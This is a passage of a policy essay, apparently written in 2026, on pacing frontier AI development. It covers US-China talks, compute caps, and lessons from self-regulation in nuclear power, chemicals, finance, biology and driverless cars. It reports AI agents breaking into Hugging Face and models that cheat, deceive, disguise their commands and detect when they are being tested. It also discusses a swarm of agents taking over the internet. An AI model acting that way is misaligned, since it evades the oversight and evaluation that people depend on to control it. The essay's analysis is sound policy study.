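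His preference has an advantage, since a company that spends 15% of its computing power recklessly would still satisfy a cap. But somebody has to decide when a model is safe enough to meet a safety threshold, and companies will argue about every case. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity avoids that argument by using a number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would help, but less than other measures, partly because companies could game the number. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

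### Rivals and newcomers

In October, Meta's newest Muse models reached the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that this ended any hope of pacing, because a coordinated effort fails if one party doesn't comply, and Zuckerberg wants to go faster. This is a strong objection to a voluntary agreement. It is also the main argument for a law, which would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed.

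An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind. If he is right, the year or two he hopes to gain could use up the whole American lead. He would protect that lead with tighter controls on chips. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore require an international deal.

Sacks worries about the opposite effect, that rules will protect the leading companies. Even a law that covered only frontier developers could do this, because a start-up approaching the frontier would have to pay for audits and evaluators while trying to catch up with companies worth a trillion dollars or more. Government might pay for the evaluators, which would also make them more independent.

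Unlike these fixed costs, the waiting period falls hardest on the company with the best model, because that company gives up the most by not using its model. A developer that is catching up might not have to wait if its new model doesn't advance the frontier. Amodei's speed limit would therefore tend to bring the leading labs closer together, which helps newcomers but may also make the race tighter. In most of the race models, a tighter race makes labs less careful.

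### Lost benefits and stored computing power

Delay can also cause deaths by postponing cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade. Suppose a one-year delay led to six million deaths that AI could have prevented, a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, since six million is about 0.07% of the world's population. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at zero, as Huang does, should oppose any delay, while someone who puts it at even 1% should accept a year's delay that removes a tenth of it.

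wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would last forever. On this view, AI advances quickly only because of enormous investment, which depends on momentum. If investors lost their nerve, progress would fall back to the slow improvement of computer chips, and people might never build a superintelligence, which the author considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

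This worry is reasonable for a complete halt but applies much less to pacing, under which companies would keep selling models and could give customers some of the computing power they now use for research. Anthropic's investors, at least, did not panic on 30 November. Amodei also rejects a full pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely.

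A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends, if companies stop training but continue to buy chips and improve their methods. This effect is known as an overhang. In the AI Futures model, as ronbodkin describes it, computing power grows by about 180% a year, so after a one-year halt a lab could train its next model with 2.8 times as much. People would have less time to get used to each new level of capability, and evaluators would face a bigger change all at once.

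The effects of a limit depend heavily on its design. annawang would let training continue during a waiting period, because delaying training lets better methods accumulate unused. Larsen and Dean's cap would also slow the discovery of those methods, but companies could still accumulate chips, so a government would have to relax the cap gradually rather than end it on a fixed date.

### What would anyone do with the time?

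Amodei thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense, because nobody could say how labs would use it. The models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because the models of 2026 cheat, deceive and attack, so researchers can now observe the behaviour they need to study.

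That is a good reason to think a month of safety research is worth more now than it was then. But the same reasoning could justify waiting again, since the models of 2028 will presumably be even more informative. Amodei's answer is that the risk of a swarm of agents taking over the internet leaves little time to wait.

People who expect the danger to come soon often want to stop AI development altogether. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project would like to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first thought Amodei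 was offering to slow down to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

Amodei is also a little unfair to the 2023 pause letter, which did propose using the time to write shared safety rules and have outsiders audit them. That work didn't require more capable models to study. More than three years after the letter, the companies that signed the White House accord still had until the end of December to hire an auditor.

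## Talks between governments

An American law can't bind Chinese developers, so Amodei's plan ends with an understanding between the US and China. By early December 2026 the two governments had promised to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents, but neither had promised to limit anything.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, were hampered by a mismatch in the two sides' expertise and aims. The US sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). China seems to have seen the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).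 Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI. The talks resumed in 2026.

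| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold new talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must take part in major military decisions, according to the US |

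The September agreement is very short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes three sentences from each government's statement, and the two passages are nearly identical. They set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits", schedule another exchange for November and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

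The military promise made in Shenzhen is harder to confirm. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced it on television afterwards. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi Jinping called for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", but it mentions neither a military agreement nor the exchange due that month.

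The new dialogue began inside a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That could be useful, because negotiators who also handle tariffs and chips have something to offer in return for a safety promise. It also exposes the talks to trade disputes, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Ng adds that Huang had just resigned from Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, which probably made chips harder to discuss.

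### Beijing's answer to pacing

Two days after Amodei's September essay proposing an AI slowdown, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). Guo was answering a question about the essay, which also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026)). His remark doesn't show that China refuses to slow down, because Beijing would have objected to these requests whatever else the essay contained, and he didn't say how China would respond to a slowdown that treated both countries alike.

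Other Chinese officials have sounded more worried. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. It also reports Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". When presidents Xi and Trump met on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards, which Trump resisted, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

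Xi risked little by saying this, though. A country that is behind gains if only the leading country slows down, and it may suspect that a common limit would keep it in second place. Nobody will know whether Beijing would accept a limit until someone offers one without a chip ban.

### Britain's proposed pact

On 30 November Andy Burnham called for urgent international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

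- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail is much more demanding than it sounds. A day earlier, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A government that took it literally would have to stop developers from building more capable models until somebody found such a method. Burnham didn't propose that, so the guardrail presumably describes a goal. A country could write the second and third guardrails into law and check whether they were being followed.

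Hassabis endorsed the call. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the compact. Xi already uses nearly the same words about human control. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

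A deal between governments may also come too late. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants one in 2027. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months of his September essay, that could happen between March and September of that year. In the meantime, the institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered to help other countries with testing.

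### What talks can do without a limit

A hotline is mainly useful for preventing mistakes. A scholar at Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese hospital. Investigators there would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers, and a quick call from Washington might have prevented a crisis. But OpenAI needed about nine days after the breach to work out that the agents were its own, and until then Washington would have had nothing useful to say. A hotline therefore depends on companies noticing their own failures and on governments being willing to admit them, even though an honest report may reveal how capable a country's models have become.

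ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter as much as the AI channel, since soldiers are likely to decide how to respond to a suspected attack.

Talks can also correct false beliefs about how fast a rival is moving, but only if the rival offers proof. Around 1960, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs ended that belief, and Soviet reassurances could hardly have done the same. Correcting a false belief also helps only if the truth is reassuring. In some race models, a developer cuts more corners when it learns that its rival is close behind.

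Agreeing on tests is more promising. If American and Chinese testers measured a model's hacking ability in the same way, each government could understand the other's warnings without seeing the model. Gilad Abiri goes further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) and proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Common requirements would begin to look like restraint, though each country would still enforce them on its own companies. The Tsinghua scholar also favours joint exercises and exchanges about testing, and thinks a sweeping agreement is "unrealistic".

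Talks can't replace a limit if each side would gain by racing regardless of what the other did. If both would rather hold back and lack only trust, talks might be enough. They may also lead to a stronger agreement, but the best-known precedent is ambiguous. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963 limited no weapons. Less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so there is little reason to credit the hotline.

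### What a limit would need

To limit computing power by agreement, governments would first need to know where the chips are. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, but a determined government could spread its work among many smaller ones that are easier to hide.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, which is much harder. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and help build a more capable model in the afternoon. An inspector could pick a random hour, ask for the records and rerun a sample of the work to see whether the results match. But that would mean letting a Chinese inspector examine an American company's code and weights, or the reverse. Sealed meters inside the chips would reveal less, but each side would have to trust meters that the other might have tampered with. Recursive self-improvement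 would be especially hard to detect, because much of it consists of many small experiments that don't stand out the way one enormous training run does. As methods improve, developers can also do more with the same computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

An agreement also needs consequences for cheating. No court can impose a fine that would matter to China or the United States, so the realistic penalty is that the other side starts racing again or withholds something valuable. This works only if inspectors catch the cheat before it gains a decisive advantage. A country with a nine-month lead could probably accept inspections that took three months to detect a secret programme, but a country already behind would not have that margin. China might therefore reasonably insist on stricter inspections than America does.

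### Does slowing down hand China the lead?

The strongest evidence that America can slow down without falling behind China is its lead in computing hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

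Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would let American companies use 15% of their computing power for research on new capabilities. At Colossus 2, that 15% would still be about twice Huawei's total computing power at Horinger. If Horinger's computing power grew by 180% a year, the growth rate in the AI Futures model, it would take about two and a half years to reach Colossus 2's present level.

These comparisons are between two buildings, but a Chinese company can use several at once or rent computing power abroad. Chinese models are also much closer to American ones than the hardware would suggest. Castillo and Chan note that they are often cheaper to use and, by some measures, just as capable. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest public American models. TechNode (2026) reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference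 code for Huawei Ascend chips* that, according to the company, Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that China can train frontier models without Nvidia, but using Huawei's chips this way does free other chips for training.

A fourteenfold gap in hardware can shrink to a gap of months in models because followers can read what the leaders publish, train on leading models' answers, and skip approaches that have already failed. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead may be longer than public comparisons show.

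A delay of a few months is therefore unlikely to give China the lead, but a delay of the one or two years that Amodei hopes to gain might. Open-weight models also complicate any agreement. No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a limit would have to apply before release.

### Do export controls help or hurt?

Some critics think the United States is largely racing alone. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. If so, the United States could slow down without waiting for a treaty. But a company with purely commercial aims can still build a system it can't control, so China's peaceful intentions wouldn't remove the danger.

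The essay's main complaint is that export controls prevent any worldwide safety regime, which can't work without China. It also warns that if each side believes the other is about to build a decisive weapon, one of them might attack data centres, or Beijing might move against Taiwan, where a single company makes the most advanced chips. The essay quotes Amodei warning in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and accuses him of promoting that race now.

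US controls don't make dialogue impossible, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips and overseas data centres on 16 November, and three days later Xi still met Trump and talked about AI safety. Controls may still make a binding limit harder to reach, because China has little reason to let in inspectors from a country that is trying to hold it back.

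Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", because he thinks limiting China's access to chips keeps American companies far enough ahead to slow down. Epoch AI's figures make this plausible. But the controls only make slowing down possible, and someone still has to decide to do it. Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that Washington has no plans to use that lead to slow down for safety.

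The United States could also use chips as a bargaining counter, by offering to sell China better ones in return for inspections. Stafford and Trager propose a similar trade, in which a leading state shares technology with a rival that accepts limits. The offer of chips may be losing value. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own. He thinks they are "probably many years behind", and if he is right, Washington still has some time to make the trade.

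## Other industries: self-regulation, inspection and moratoria

Other fields have already tried most of the arrangements proposed for frontier AI, and some worked much better than others. Chemical makers signed a voluntary safety code, nuclear operators set up their own inspection body, and stockbrokers pay for their own regulator. Biologists have paused risky experiments, and driverless car companies compete under permits that a state can restrict.

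### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

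The code listed more than 100 management practices but required no specific results. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each decided by how much, and using less office paper could count. Chief executives signed annual self-assessments that no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code.

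King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

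Firms that joined were already dirtier than similar firms, and they improved no faster than firms that stayed out. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The evidence therefore shows that the code didn't help, but not that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

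King and Lenox think the code may have acted as a "smoke screen". A careless firm that joined looked the same as a careful one, so it could improve its reputation without spending much on pollution control. Their study is limited because it measured routine pollution rather than accidents, and because members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms. But the industry later changed the programme in the direction they recommended. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify.

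The White House accord improves on the original Responsible Care by requiring outside auditors, but it also lets each company write its own standards.

### Nuclear operators who pay for each other's accidents

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The operators fund this private body, yet in *Hostages of Each Other* Rees credits it with transforming safety across the industry.

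As the title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests, nuclear operators depended on each other's safety, because another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. They also had a financial stake in it. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

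INPO's inspectors also knew what to look for, since many were experienced plant operators. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an exceptional safety record. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, think it helped that INPO worked with three levels of each company: ordinary workers, managers and senior executives. Executives who hear directly from inspectors can't easily claim they weren't told about problems.

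Operators had little reason to keep safety methods from each other. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by regulators, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Illinois. AI companies share some safety findings too, but they compete for the same customers and researchers.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant that ignored INPO. According to King and Lenox, Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Devanney has a low opinion of the commission's inspectors and gives the credit to mutual insurance. It's hard to say who is right, because every plant had both the insurance and the regulator.

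It's also hard to measure INPO's effect. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews, but every American operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. And inspection can miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid.

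### Brokers who pay for their own regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposed standards body, is much less voluntary than the word "self-regulation" suggests. Thomas explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that brokers must belong to it and that its rules have the force of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, can add or delete rules. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

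Even with this backing, FINRA has often been lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a former head of enforcement who said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, using only public records, found at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that sue over investments, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but FINRA could have consulted the same records.

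Hassabis's body would begin without FINRA's legal powers. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that labs at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs, which would turn self-regulation into a form of restraint. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Kahn's readers that he understands why Hassabis would start with a voluntary scheme, but that it needs a clear timetable for becoming compulsory. Amodei prefers to model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration and give it the power from the start to block releases (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

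Tests before release would miss models that a developer uses only in-house, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Thomas's design would require safety tests for these models too. It would also let a government supervisor write a rule if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline. Congress would have to make membership in the industry body compulsory and exempt safety coordination from competition law.

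To make the body less dependent on the labs, Thomas would fund it with a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This partly answers Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators. But Google both supplies computing power and develops frontier models, so one of the body's main funders would still be a company it inspects.

The idea attracted unusually broad support. Even Sacks, who called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, thought a FINRA for AI had merit and would be better than direct government regulation. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted such a body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The Trump administration circulated a draft order to create one, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports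 that the order stalled.

In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, had just accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). He has a commercial interest in making that accusation, but if the three largest labs write the rules, smaller companies have good reason to want most of the body's members to be independent.

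### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

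The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, mainly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

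So the scientists used the time well, and they knew what they needed to agree on before they could start again. It is less clear that they needed to stop at all. Recombinant DNA caused no known disaster, and the authorities later relaxed most of the guidelines. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. But the scientists couldn't have known the risk was low, and a seven-month delay was a fairly small sacrifice for finding out more.

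The pause was also easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and nobody was selling a product yet. But it had no effect on secret research. In the same years, the Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, was setting up a hidden programme to develop them using genetic engineering.

The American pause on some virus research was longer and achieved less. In 2011 two research teams revealed they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House halted new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily, but later let some of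 their projects continue.

During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, which ran to more than 1,000 pages, and got recommendations from an advisory board. The pause ended after three years, in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky projects before funding them. Over the next few years the department reviewed only a handful, and critics complained that it did so in secret. There was still no agreement on which experiments were worth the risk, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another halt to funding.

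Both pauses relied on a government that could stop much of the work by refusing to fund it. No single funder could stop frontier AI work that way, so a government that wanted similar leverage over AI companies would probably have to control their computing power.

### Driverless cars under permits

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has some of the best safety figures of any AI product. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about three instead of about 58).

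The company did these calculations itself, but it has to report its crashes to federal regulators, and it publishes the data so that others can check its work. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures are also weak evidence about deaths. US crashes kill roughly one person per 80 million miles driven, so even human drivers would be expected to cause only three or four deaths over this distance.

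Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and reported more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing ramp closure signs. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, but on 5 November three of its cars entered another closed section, near San Francisco. The next day one of its cars tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

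On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states without being ordered to, and issued further recalls that month (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

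Nobody had been hurt in the November incidents, but California could act on near misses because it had issued Waymo's permit. It could also forbid freeway driving without stopping the service in cities. Market discipline alone hadn't solved the problem. Waymo had a strong incentive to keep its passengers safe, and it tried to fix the fault in May, but many of the people at risk were road workers who weren't its customers.

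The permit system has also removed a competitor. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state said the company had withheld information about the accident, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. Waymo kept operating and grew. Competition seems to have worked reasonably well here, with a regulator that could punish one company and leave another alone.

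### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

Five features help explain why some of these arrangements worked better than others. Outsiders need to be able to see the harm. Firms can watch each other more easily when there are few of them, and they have more reason to do so if an accident at one damages the reputation of all. A backup regulator can punish firms that ignore their peers. Small accidents give everyone a chance to learn before a large one.

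| Case | Visible harm | Few firms | Shared reputation | Regulator in reserve | Small accidents to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Partly, through emissions reports | No | Yes | Not for enforcing the code | Yes |
| Nuclear power | To inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stockbrokers | Often only after the loss | No | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | None known | Few laboratories | Yes, among scientists | Mainly a public funder | None known |
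| Virus research | Rarely | Few laboratories | Yes, among scientists | Mainly a public funder | Some |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI | In public products, rarely in-house | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, so far |

Frontier AI's clearest advantage for inspection is its small number of firms. Six companies signed the White House accord, compared with about 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's study, so inspectors could realistically visit all six. But an American inspectorate wouldn't cover Chinese developers.

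Shared reputation gives AI companies less reason to care about each other's safety than it gave nuclear operators. Although most pollsters ask about AI in general rather than about particular companies, customers can leave one lab for another after an accident, whereas a town can't easily switch to a different reactor. A lab may also gain from a rival's failure. Congress could strengthen the incentive by making frontier companies insure each other, as nuclear operators do. Each company would then have a financial reason to want on-site inspections of its rivals, though the damage from a catastrophe could still exceed their combined assets.

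The government has only some of the powers it would need to back up self-regulation in AI. In June the Commerce Department showed that it could use export controls to take a model off the market within days, and several states require companies to report incidents. But export controls are an awkward tool for safety, and no American agency has a clear legal duty to inspect frontier labs and stop dangerous work inside them. If INPO's success depended on the government's power to shut a plant, as Rees believed, a standards body for AI would need similar support from the start. FINRA's record suggests that this support is necessary but not enough, since a regulator can have strong powers and rarely use them.

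Harm inside AI companies is the hardest for outsiders to see. King and Lenox suggest that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and know what is going on. Embedded evaluators could fill this role if a law gave their findings consequences. Without such a law, they would lack the backing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives INPO's inspectors.

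AI companies have had small accidents to learn from, and they changed their monitoring after the summer of 2026. But if Amodei's forecast is right, they may have only months to learn this way, whereas the nuclear industry had decades to study faulty valves and tired operators.

### Where the comparisons break down

Six cases can't settle the question, and someone who chose others could reach a different answer. Hollywood has run its own film ratings for decades without a government censor, which would strengthen the case for self-regulation. Adding tobacco would weaken it, because cigarette makers promised in 1954 to cooperate with health authorities and then spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Researchers also tend to study dramatic successes and failures, so they may have overlooked schemes with modest results.

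The outcomes aren't measured in the same way either. King and Lenox counted chemical companies' emissions, Rees interviewed people, and Waymo compared crash rates. Only King and Lenox compared firms that joined a scheme with similar firms that didn't, so their evidence is the strongest of the six, and it is also the least encouraging for voluntary promises. But they warn against generalising from a single programme, and AI companies may care more about catastrophe than chemical companies cared about routine pollution, since AI companies' own employees could be among the victims.

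None of these industries made a product that could help design its own replacement. An inspector who returned to a nuclear plant after two years found much the same reactor, but an evaluator who returns to an AI lab after a few months might find a model that behaves quite differently. Unlike a reactor, some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a good result as an engineer relies on a pressure gauge.

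Virus research is the closest parallel to frontier AI development, because a virus can spread and evolve after it escapes. But an AI system, unlike a virus, could read the safety rules and look for a way around them. Biologists could also keep their most dangerous experiments in sealed laboratories, while AI companies want to use their most capable models every day to write code and do research.
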